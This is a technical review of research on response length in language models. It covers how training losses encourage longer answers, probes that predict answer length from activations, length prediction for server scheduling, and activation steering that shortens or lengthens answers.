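Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, also give longer responses as training goes on, but for different reasons. Much of their reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable answers. In maths, for instance, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so there is no judge who might prefer a longer response. Training will favour more working if it leads to more correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 wrote an average of 14,628 tokens per answer, with a limit of about 32,000.

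The loss can make answers longer for reasons unrelated to correctness. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several answers to each problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Training makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The original version averages the loss over the tokens of each answer separately. Suppose two wrong answers both score 0.5 below the average, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000. Each token of the long answer is then penalized a tenth as much. Correct answers are reinforced more per token when they are short, so the loss favors length only among wrong answers. *Olmo 3* avoids this by dividing the loss by the total number of tokens across all the answers, so that every token counts equally.

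Dividing by an answer's length thus helps prevent longer answers in DPO but helps cause them in GRPO. DPO's reward is a sum over the answer's tokens, so dividing by length stops length from counting as quality. In GRPO, the checker sets the reward beforehand, so the division only reduces the penalty per token for a wrong answer as the answer gets longer.

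## Can the length of an answer be read from a model's activations?

A linear probe can roughly predict the length of an answer from a model's activations before the model has written any of it. On grade-school maths problems, one probe's predictions were off by about 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. It is harder to tell whether the model represents length itself, because the activations also contain other information that helps predict length.

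### Four kinds of length

Suppose a user asks for a summary of about 100 words and the model writes 150 tokens. After the model has written 40 tokens, 110 remain. Before it started writing, the best forecast of the total might have been 140 tokens. The requested length is 100 words regardless of how much the model writes.

A probe could pick up each of these for a fairly uninteresting reason. Language models have to keep track of word order, so their activations should contain something close to the number of tokens written so far. The requested length is in the prompt. A forecast of the total length might reflect only the type of question.

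The number remaining can come from subtraction. If one linear probe can predict the total from the activations $h_t$ and another can predict the number written so far, their difference is also a linear probe:

$$\hat{r}_t = \hat{T} - \hat{t} = (w_T - w_t) \cdot h_t + (b_T - b_t)$$

So a good score on remaining tokens doesn't mean that the model keeps a separate record of them.

### Forecasts before the answer begins

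Merzouk and colleagues ran the most thorough tests. They used three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained a Completion Length Probe to predict the total length $T$ from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe is linear, but its input covers all the layers at once, about 135,000 numbers for Llama. That is far more than the number of training questions in any of the datasets, so a score on those questions would not show whether the probe works, and they scored it on separate questions.

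Five of their seven datasets contain ordinary questions. In the other two, Count and Countdown, the prompt tells the model to count up to or down from a number no larger than 300, which fixes the length of a correct answer. The baseline is to guess the median length of the test answers every time. No other single guess has a lower average error, so a probe that beats it must have some information about individual answers. The table shows the probe's error as a fraction of the baseline's:

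| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 0.76 | 0.69 | not run |
| Count | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Countdown | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

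The probe was more accurate in every comparison, but on ordinary questions it removed only 12% to 43% of the error. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because an answer's length depends partly on chance, which no forecast made at the end of the prompt can predict.

For Llama on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues also measured how much of the forecast one could get from the prompt's wording. They fitted a linear model to the length of the prompt and the words in it, without using any activations:

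| What the prediction uses | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess the median) | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| Nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The last row is roughly the best achievable result. The probe closes 69% of the gap between predicting the median and that result, while the prediction from wording closes 34%. About half of the probe's improvement can therefore be achieved using no information about the model and only crude information about the question.

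The other half may not be information that only the model has. The network computes its activations from the prompt, so a good enough reader of the prompt could in principle make the same forecast. For example, someone who worked out how many steps a maths problem needs would do better than someone who counted its words. The comparison shows that the probe uses more than surface features, but the extra information could be about something other than length, such as the number of steps. The comparison also covers only one model and one dataset.

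### Small nonlinear probes and reasoning models

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, had already predicted answer length from the activations of four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The prompts were everyday requests from the UltraChat and Alpaca collections. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, and they chose the model layer and probe size that worked best. The predictions correlated strongly with the true lengths in all four models. The same kind of probe gave weaker correlations on the untuned base models.

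Dong and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes the randomness that limited the forecasts on GSM8K. This makes the task easier, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable. They also cut answers off at random points and added the activations from those points to their data. They kept each answer and its shortened versions together when they split the data into training and test sets, so the test sets probably contain some partial answers. If so, the results mix forecasts from the prompt with predictions made partway through an answer.

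In a separate test on UltraChat prompts, they compared models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, probes did better on larger models. In Merzouk and colleagues' one result on a larger model, the forecast for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K had 0.71 times the error of always guessing the median length, almost the same as for Llama-3.1-8B.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, used linear probes to predict how many tokens of reasoning a reasoning model would write before its final answer. The probes used only activations from the point where the reasoning is about to start. On the MATH dataset, the predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the actual counts, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

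A probe that had only learned to recognise hard problems would also predict length, because reasoning models write more on harder problems. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activations on the easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels from those on each harder level. The four resulting directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They take this as evidence that the models set the amount of reasoning in advance along one direction. But they built these directions by comparing easy problems with hard ones, so the directions could just as well represent difficulty. Measuring how well the probe predicts length among problems of the same level would help distinguish the two explanations.

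### When the prompt asks for a length

The requested length causes a similar problem in *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The LARFT method trains a model to follow length instructions by rewarding answers close to the requested number of words and by training the model to count the words in its own answers. To see what this training did inside Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang, Du and colleagues fitted linear probes at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the length of the whole answer from the activations at its first token. The correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10. It was higher after LARFT than in the original model or in one trained with the length reward alone.

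The team describes this as planning, but a probe could score well by picking up the number in the prompt. The prompts asked for specific lengths, between 128 and 512 words, and a model that follows its instructions will write about as many words as requested.

This would also explain why LARFT scored highest. Training made the model follow length instructions more closely, so the requested length became a better predictor of the actual length. A probe that read only the request would have improved even if the model's activations had not changed. Ruling this out would require checking whether the probe can distinguish longer answers from shorter ones when the prompts ask for the same length. The sample was also small, with 100 prompts in a mix of Chinese and English.

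### Reading length while the model writes

The number of tokens written so far is much easier to read. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families shorten single sentences. They trained a small neural network to predict each token's position in the shortened sentence from the activations at that token. The network explained up to 99% of the variance in position when it was given the attention output of the second layer.

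This makes sense, because Llama models get their information about word order through attention. The probe needed slightly more than the position in the whole text, since prompts differ in length and the count has to start where the summary starts. But these summaries are very short (one reference summary had 9 words), so the result doesn't show that a model could count this accurately over 500 tokens.

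No single entry of the activation vector came close to this accuracy. In Llama-2-13B, the best entry explained 11% of the variance when the prompt didn't mention length. When the prompt gave the original sentence's length and the number of tokens to keep, the best entry explained 38%. The count is therefore spread over many entries, and the wording of the request affects which entries encode it.

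Zhang and colleagues also found that a linear probe at the last token could predict the length of a finished answer from about the second layer onward.

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second linear probe, the Remaining Count Probe, to predict how many tokens were left at every point in an answer. It beat the best constant guess for all three models on every dataset they tested. On GSM8K with Llama, its error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for the constant. But a constant is a weak baseline, because the number remaining falls by one with every token, so a probe that detected only how much the model had written would also beat it.

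In one control experiment, they trained the same kind of probe after shuffling the targets within each answer, so that it could learn roughly how long an answer was but not how far the model had got. This probe's error was 67.6 tokens, hardly better than the constant, so most of the first probe's improvement came from tracking progress through the answer.

The exact countdown is a tougher comparison. It starts from the forecast at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token the model writes, so the count of tokens written is exact but the estimate of the total never changes. On GSM8K with Llama, its error was 44.0 tokens, about 7 more than the probe's. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. In most cases, the activations partway through an answer therefore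 contain some new information about how much is still to come. That information could simply be that the model has reached the last step of a calculation.

### Where in the network

Across these studies, the running count fairly consistently appears in the first few layers and the forecast appears later. Merzouk and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer of Qwen3-4B and found that most of the improvement in predicting the number of remaining tokens came in the middle third of the network. That fits the sharp rise around layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

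The studies' results differ after that. Dong and colleagues found that length was easiest to read from the middle layers and that the signal partly faded towards the end. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy levelled off without falling, and in the reasoning models that Sheng and colleagues studied, it kept improving with depth. The studies used different models, probes and kinds of length, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

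### The jump at "Wait"

If a model notices a mistake and starts to correct it, its estimate of the number of tokens remaining should suddenly rise. The Remaining Count Probe can show this because its predictions, unlike an exact countdown, can go up. Merzouk and colleagues looked for a rise at the word "Wait", which models often use to begin a correction. They had to use a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, because the larger ones rarely made mistakes on GSM8K. The word never appeared in Llama's 1,313 test answers.

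"Wait" appeared 55 times in Qwen3-4B's answers. The probe's estimate jumped by an average of 73 tokens at these points, and it rose in 95% of cases. At other words in similar positions, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens on average. Out of 7,938 different tokens, "Wait" had the largest average jump.

However, the probe may just have learned that "Wait" means a long answer. In the training answers, "Wait" tends to come before a lot more text, so adding a fixed amount to the predicted length whenever it appears would make the probe more accurate. This would be easy to learn because the probe's input includes every layer and the embedding of the current token. The comparison words can't rule this out, because they matched "Wait" only in position and in the probe's overall error on the answer.

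There is some evidence that the estimate doesn't depend only on the current token. In one example, it went from 71 to 277 at "Wait" and stayed near 200 or above for the next six tokens. A weight on the embedding of "Wait" would affect only that position, so the later activations must have carried something forward, but this could still be a trace of the word itself. A better test would be to look only at occurrences of "Wait" and see whether the estimate jumps more when the correction that follows is longer.

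The estimates were also poor in absolute terms. In the same example, the probe predicted 277 remaining tokens when there were about 800. All 55 occurrences were in the half of the answers where the probe did worst.

### From one dataset to another

If models had a general-purpose representation of remaining length, a probe trained on one kind of text should work on others. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by training the Remaining Count Probe on one dataset and checking whether it predicted remaining length on another better than that dataset's own median did. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28, both when trained on Count and tested on Countdown, and never on ordinary questions.

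They suggest this is because the length of a counting answer depends on a single number in the prompt, so the probe can rely on anything that correlates with that number. Ordinary questions vary more, so the probe has to find something more general.

Countdown probably allows an even simpler shortcut. When a model counts down to zero, the number it has just written is also how many numbers are left. A probe that relied on this would get Count backwards, because there the latest number is how many the model has already written. Llama's results fit this explanation. The Countdown probe had an error of about 4 tokens on its own task and 184 on Count, compared with 118 for a constant guess.

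Probes also transferred inconsistently between ordinary datasets. A probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k worked on MMLU-Pro, but on GSM8K it was off by an average of 108 tokens, while always guessing the median length was off by only 70. A probe that ranks answers correctly but guesses 100 tokens too high every time would also have a large average error, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents length along different directions in the two datasets. Dong and colleagues used correlations, which ignore a constant error, and found fairly strong ones even when they tested a probe on a different collection of prompts. But their two collections, UltraChat and Alpaca, are more alike than long reasoning problems and grade-school maths.

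### Is the relationship linear?

Merzouk and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues were able to forecast length with only linear probes. So at least some of the information that predicts length can be read linearly from the activations, both at the end of the prompt and during the answer.

This is a weaker claim than that a model has a length direction. The main probes in the first of these studies combined all the layers, and no single layer of Qwen3-4B did as well as all of them together. The information may be spread over several directions in different layers, each tracking something slightly different, such as the type of question or the number of steps left.

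Moon and colleagues' probe read the running count almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the model stores the count linearly. The probe had a hidden layer with 100 units, so it could also read a count stored along a curve.

The probe that Dong and colleagues used gives a rough check of whether length lies along a single direction. They tried hidden layers with between 1 and 1,024 units. A probe with one unit can use only a single direction, and its prediction is a straight line that goes flat at one end. Accuracy kept improving up to about 16 units, whereas extra units should hardly help if length lay neatly along one direction. This suggests either several directions or some curvature, but very small networks are also harder to train, so part of the improvement may come from easier training. Fitting a linear and a nonlinear probe to the same activations would be a much cleaner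 test. Sheng and colleagues list the lack of such a comparison among the limitations of their work.

### Answers that never finish

Merzouk and colleagues stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens and discarded any that were unfinished. With Llama, this removed almost no answers from GSM8K and the counting tasks, 5 to 14% from MMLU-Pro, about 15% from MATH and 31 to 37.5% from OpenThoughts-1k. Dong and colleagues also dropped incomplete answers and those over 1,000 tokens.

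This makes the estimates too low. Suppose four answers to a question would have 600, 900, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens. They average 1,500, but only the first two are within the limit, and those average 750. A probe trained on the remaining answers would learn to predict about 750. The test answers went through the same filter, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

The missing answers may matter a lot, because very long answers are some of the most interesting for a study of verbosity. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports that the lengths of answers to real requests follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very long answers are much more common than in a bell curve. This problem probably has little effect on the GSM8K results, but the OpenThoughts-1k results apply only to problems that the model could finish quickly.

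Researchers also don't yet know whether a model's activations show that an answer will run past any reasonable limit. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a reasoning model will ever reach a conclusion.

### Predicting length to run servers

Much of the work on reading length from activations comes from engineers who want to run servers efficiently. A long answer can delay several short ones queued behind it. Generating the shortest answers first reduces the average wait, but the server has to estimate which answers will be short. An early method used a version of BERT trained to predict length from the prompt alone. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) describes more recent methods that reuse the activations the language model already computes.

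One of these is TRAIL. Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, explain how it makes its first estimate. The server takes the activations at one layer and averages them over the tokens of the prompt $x$ to get $h(x)$. A small network $g$ then assigns a probability to each of $K$ ranges of length. If $c_k$ is a typical length for range $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat{n}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(h(x))\big)_k \, c_k$$

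TRAIL updates its estimate as the model writes and gives priority to requests with the least left to do.

Predicting a single length can be misleading. If a prompt has an even chance of leading to 100 or 500 tokens, the average is 300, which is wrong either way. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* therefore recommends predicting a distribution of lengths, so that the server can account for the risk of a very long answer.

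These engineers care about accuracy and have no reason to prefer linear probes. *OUTLETS* (2026) predicts length from the activations of a draft model, a small network that many servers use to speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead for the large model to check. The draft model has to predict beyond the next token, and its activations predict length better than simple probes on the large model do. So even a nonlinear probe on the large model can miss information that would help to predict length.

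### Does the model use the forecast?

*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that if a model can decide when to produce the end token, its activations must already contain signals about the eventual length. That doesn't follow, because a model could stop just because the answer is complete at that point, as you can walk to the end of a street without knowing how many steps it will take.

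A probe could predict an answer's length from the difficulty of the problem or the type of text, even if nothing in the network represents length.

The forecast also doesn't seem to depend on whether the model represents its later words in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict specific upcoming tokens in ordinary text. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on token frequency. Length forecasts work over hundreds of tokens, so they probably rely on general features of the task.

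Dong et al. and Sheng et al. both describe their findings as planning. Merzouk et al. avoid the word because neither their probes nor their steering experiment shows that the model uses the length estimate.

Dong and colleagues told tuned models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it, and compared these estimates with the lengths of answers they had already collected. For most models the rank correlation was only slightly above zero, far below what the probes achieved. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so the models' unfamiliarity with tokens as a unit can't explain this result. The gap is weak evidence about whether models use the length information that probes find, because a network may well use information that it can't report.

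Dai and colleagues found that users can alter a request so that the predicted length drops far more than the actual length. The activations behind the prediction can therefore change a lot without a matching change in when the model stops, which suggests that activations can carry information about length without controlling it. However, the altered requests look nothing like ordinary ones.

In the other result, Zhang and colleagues trained four models only to count the words in text the models had written. This hardly affected how well the models followed length instructions. Qwen2.5-3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. The team then rewarded the models for hitting the requested length, and they scored about 4 points higher on average than models that had received the reward without the counting training. If the counting training did improve the models'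 sense of length, it did little to help them follow length instructions until they were also rewarded for doing so.

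## Does pushing activations along a length direction shorten or lengthen answers?

Pushing activations along a length direction can shorten or lengthen answers, within a limited range. In one large test on an 8-billion-parameter model, answers to maths problems averaged 227 tokens without a push and between 155 and 283 with one, depending on its strength and sign. Stronger pushes tended to produce broken text or answers that didn't end. But a direction that changes length may represent something other than length, such as a request to be brief or a tendency to double-check.

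### Building a vector and adding it

Stolfo and colleagues built their conciseness vector $u$ by comparing prompts with and without a request for brevity. They took 50 requests from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and added phrases such as "Be concise". They built a verbosity vector in the same way, using phrases such as "Provide a long answer".

To choose a layer, the researchers tried several on separate prompts and measured how well steering worked at each. They also used GPT-2, an older language model, to check whether steering had damaged the text. Steered text that GPT-2 could predict unusually easily was probably repetitive. For length, they chose layer 12 of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B, a larger one from Google.

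For the strength, one reference point is how far a real request moves the activations. If $\bar{z}$ is the average projection onto $u$ for prompts that contain the request, then the strength

$$c = \bar{z} - u \cdot h$$

moves a new activation $h$ to that average. If prompts with the request average 7 and the new one has a projection of 2, the strength is 5. Stolfo and colleagues used this formula directly for instructions about format. For length they tried several fixed strengths, since there is no single correct degree of brevity. They then added $c\,u$ to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every token position.

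Merzouk and colleagues got their vector from the weights of their Remaining Count Probe. The probe reads all layers at once, so they split its weights by layer. They scaled one layer's weights to unit norm, multiplied them by a strength $\alpha$, and added the result to that layer's activations at every position. A positive $\alpha$ raises the probe's estimate of the tokens remaining. If the model uses something like this estimate to determine when to stop, its answers should get longer.

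Probe weights are a slightly awkward choice for steering, because a probe can give little or no weight to activation entries that change with length, as the toy example showed. Merzouk and colleagues also fitted one probe to all layers together, so its weights for one layer may differ from those of a probe fitted to that layer alone.

### Steering with a request for brevity

Stolfo and colleagues first steered Phi-3 on 50 prompts that said nothing about length. Answers got steadily shorter as the strength of the conciseness vector increased. One prompt asked for a movie plot involving dreams, fist fighting and a superpower:

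| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The 23-word plot still includes a dream, a fight and a superpower. On the same 50 prompts, the verbosity vector made answers longer, and more so at higher strengths. Because the lengthening came from a separate vector, this doesn't show that brevity and detail are opposite ends of one line. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the individual prompt differences gives weak evidence that they are, with those for brief answers at one end and those for longer answers at the other. However, t-SNE can distort distances a good deal.

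The next test used 200 prompts that asked for at most one, two, three, four or five sentences. Adding the conciseness vector at strength 20 made Phi-3 stay within the limit significantly more often in all five cases. The vector came from requests without numbers, so it can't have contained the limit. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because anything that shortens answers will help a model stay under a maximum.

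Hitting an exact length is harder. Stolfo and colleagues built a separate vector for each instruction of the form "Answer using n sentences", with n from 1 to 5, and added it when the prompt contained the same instruction. With the vector, Phi-3 hit the target significantly more often for four of the five lengths. But the vector may only have strengthened an instruction already in the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the vector alone can set an exact length.

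GPT-4o scored quality by writing five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each original request should contain, then answering them for each response. On a sample of 100 responses, steering lowered the scores by an amount within the range that written instructions limiting the number of sentences caused without steering. Some loss is expected, since a shorter answer covers less. The study did not compare steered and prompted answers of equal length, so we don't know whether steering reduces quality more for the same brevity. It also did not compare the conciseness vector with random vectors of the same size.

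### Steering with a length probe

Merzouk and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, at three layers and seven strengths, with the same prompts and random seed each time. The table shows the average answer length, with the share of answers that hit the limit of 1,024 tokens in brackets:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 44 (0%) | 318 (25.3%) | 111 (0%) |
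| −8 | 22 (0%) | 58 (0.2%) | 155 (0%) |
| −4 | 145 (0.6%) | 166 (0%) | 213 (0.2%) |
| 0 | 232 (0.5%) | 230 (0.5%) | 227 (0.5%) |
| +4 | 202 (0.8%) | 798 (67.1%) | 240 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 862 (82.5%) | 1,023 (99.9%) | 283 (2.1%) |
| +12 | 1,024 (100%) | 1,024 (100%) | 741 (58.0%) |

At layer 24, answer length rose smoothly as the steering strength went from −8 to +8. Steered answers were on average (geometric mean) 0.65 times as long as unsteered answers to the same problem at −8, and 1.21 times as long at +8. The text also stayed fairly ordinary. The unsteered model assigned a typical probability of about 84% to each token of its own answers, compared with 73% for answers steered at −8 and 77% for those steered at +8.

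At +8, the average answer grows by 56 tokens. Roughly 13 of these come from an extra 1.6% of answers that hit the length limit, each about 800 tokens longer than usual. The other 43 or so come from answers that ended before the limit.

Steering worked much less well at the other two layers. At layer 8, a push of +4 made answers shorter instead of longer. At −8, the answers averaged 22 tokens, and the unsteered model gave each token a typical probability of only 3%, so they were probably gibberish. At layer 16, a push of +4 made two thirds of the answers reach the length limit. Only a push of −4 worked as intended at these layers without obvious damage.

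These failures may be due to the size of the push rather than to how the layers represent length. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) measured the residual stream at layer 16 of the same model and found an average norm of 9.4. A push of 4 is more than 40% of that average, and a push of 12 exceeds it. The residual stream's norm usually grows across layers, so the same $\alpha$ is probably a smaller push relative to the stream at layer 24.

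The missing comparison with random directions matters a lot here. Merzouk and colleagues note that the symmetry at layer 24, where negative pushes shorten and positive ones lengthen, is consistent with a specific effect. But a small push along almost any direction should show this symmetry. If $g$ is the gradient of the log stopping probability with respect to the activations, then

$$\Delta \log p_{\text{stop}} \approx \alpha\,(u \cdot g)$$

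and reversing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the effect. What would set a length direction apart is that the effect is large and has the sign the probe predicts. The sign was right at layer 24, but they chose that layer and the range of strengths after looking at the results. Whether the effect is unusually large is unknown without random directions to compare it with.

They didn't measure accuracy either, so we can't tell whether an answer that is a third shorter lost only unneeded words or also lost a step of the calculation.

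### Shortening breaks down suddenly

Bhandari and Wade steered four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the average difference in activations between verbose and terse examples for the same prompts, and added this vector at a layer halfway through each model while the model reasoned step by step. Pushing toward verbosity lengthened answers gradually, until they reached the limit of 2,048 tokens or the text collapsed. Shortening worked much less well. Answers became at most 12 to 30% shorter, depending on the model. A slightly stronger push made the models fail abruptly, typically by producing the end token immediately and leaving the answer empty.

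Phi-3's movie plot shrank by over 90% without failing, but a story can be told in one sentence. A chain of reasoning can't shrink as far, possibly because the model needs to write down the steps. The results are also coarse, because each strength was tested on only about 10 prompts.

Empty answers make steering look much more effective than it is. Suppose that a push leaves half the answers unchanged and makes the other half empty. Average length falls by 50%, although no answer has become more concise. Bhandari and Wade therefore left failed answers out of the median length and reported the failure rate separately. They also excluded strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed, because the collapse into empty answers had counted as the strongest effect under their original method for choosing a comparison point.

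The strength of a push can't be compared between models, just as it can't between layers. The residual stream's average norm was 9.4 in Llama and 403 in Gemma, so a push of 10 would overwhelm Llama's activations but hardly change Gemma's.

### Scaling single entries

Moon and colleagues multiplied a few entries of the activation vector instead of adding a direction. They chose the entries in the second layer's attention output that best predicted how many tokens of a summary the model had written. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, with a prompt that gave the desired length, multiplying these entries by a number above 1 generally made summaries shorter, and multiplying by a negative number made them longer. In one example, the source sentence had 22 words and the normal summary had 7. Multiplying by 10 gave a summary of 6 words, multiplying by −5 gave 10 words, and multiplying by −10 gave 19. The 19-word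 summary repeated most of the source.

This would make sense if the entries carry a running count. Enlarging them could make the summary seem further along than it is, so the model stops sooner. Scaling the entries that predicted position worst had almost no effect. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because scaling changes an entry in proportion to its usual size, so entries that are normally close to zero would hardly change. A fairer comparison would change both groups by the same amount.

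The effect also depends on the prompt and the model. When the prompt gave no length, or only the number of tokens to delete, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. Many newer open models use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. In models with this design, scaling did not control length until Moon and colleagues fine-tuned them on the summarisation task.

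A factor of 10 barely changed human ratings of Llama-2-13B-Chat's summaries. On a five-point scale, informativeness fell from 3.70 to 3.63 and conciseness stayed at 3.59. Moon and colleagues conclude that length is partly separate from meaning. But if most summaries changed by only a word or two, as in the example, the raters had little difference to notice.

### Shortening chains of reasoning

The largest reductions come from reasoning models. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) collected two solutions to each of 50 maths problems. The model to be steered wrote one, and GPT-4o wrote the other in concise mathematical notation with as little English as possible. Their steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the end of the two solutions. Adding it at every step shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's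 reasoning by 67% on GSM8K and QwQ-32B's by 51% on MATH-500 (500 competition problems). Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

To set the strength $\gamma$, Azizi and colleagues limit how much the push can change the model's next-token probabilities. They require a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon = 0.001$ between the probabilities before and after steering. To a first approximation, their rule gives

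$$\gamma = \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

where $a$ is how far the vector of token scores moves for each unit of $\gamma$. The scores can then move by only about 0.06, so no token's probability changes by as much as 10%.

It's surprising that such a small push could remove two thirds of the reasoning. If the stopping probability were the same at every step, raising it by 10% would shorten an answer by only about 9%. So either the changes must build up, perhaps because a model that starts tersely tends to continue that way, or the real push must be larger than the rule predicts. A larger push is quite possible, because the analysis covers a push at one position, while later positions also attend to earlier ones that were already steered. The constants are also estimates from 50 activations.

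The two sets of solutions differ in author and notation as well as length, so the vector might represent writing equations instead of sentences. That would shorten the reasoning even if the vector didn't represent length.

One method of this kind has a random-direction control. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B away from double-checking its work, using a pair of models that turn an activation into a written description and back. Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, and replaced the predicted doubt in each description with an ordinary next step. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions, and Vitenko added it at paragraph breaks.

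The comparisons included an ordinary difference in means between activations before normal paragraphs and activations before paragraphs starting with "Wait", a prompt asking for concise solutions, and three random vectors. The table shows the tokens saved and the change in accuracy in percentage points. The GSM8K set contains the 997 problems that the model had solved in all four earlier attempts.

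| Method | GSM8K: tokens saved | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens saved | MATH-500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Difference in means | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Prompt | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Random vectors | −18.9 to 0% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6 to −5.2% | 0 to +0.35 |

The random vectors never shortened the reasoning, so the savings from VERS aren't just a result of disturbing the model. But these vectors did lengthen it by up to 19%, so a direction unrelated to length can change the length of the reasoning by nearly as much as the 21% increase that Merzouk and colleagues found. The vectors were as large as the activations themselves, so the 19% figure doesn't carry over directly to gentler steering.

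VERS also shows that a direction can control length very effectively without representing length. Its vector represents continuing with the solution instead of doubting it, which shortens the reasoning.

Some of the checking that VERS removes is useful. On MATH-500, accuracy did not change at the easiest of the five difficulty levels but fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Length that looks like padding on easy problems can therefore be necessary on hard ones, and a fixed push does not adjust for the difference.

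### Is it better to just ask?

Prompting the model to be concise is a simpler way to shorten its answers. In a separate run on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, VERS cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, while a prompt telling the model to solve concisely and avoid repetition cut token use by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On the 322 problems that the model did not solve reliably, the prompt cut token use by 32% and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Vitenko describes the gain from VERS over a prompt on easy questions as small.

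Steering saved more tokens in each of these comparisons, but the prompt kept more accuracy. It's hard to say which offers the better trade-off, because the two methods produced answers of different lengths. Steering at a lower strength might do better. On another 400 MATH problems, halving the strength of VERS reduced the accuracy loss from 3.1 to 1.6 points, while the token savings fell only from 32.2% to 29.8%.

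When Phi-3's prompt already contained a sentence limit, adding the conciseness vector made the model keep to it more often.

### Side effects and unreliable effects

Steering can shorten answers on average while lengthening some of them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and attitudes in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the trait. Multiple-choice questions can't measure answer length, so steering might be more or less reliable for length. It would help to know how many of the 1,319 GSM8K problems got longer answers when the model was steered toward shorter ones.

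Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same trait from different kinds of prompts. The vectors worked about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. So even if a vector reliably shortens answers, we can't conclude that it is the direction the model uses for length, because quite different vectors may work just as well.

Strong steering also makes text worse in general. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to being more extraverted, at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the behaviour typically became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, GPT-4.1 rated the steered answers an average of 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80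 and 88 for answers from models that were only prompted. These averages appear to include strengths far above the best ones, so careful steering probably reduces relevance and coherence by less than this comparison suggests.

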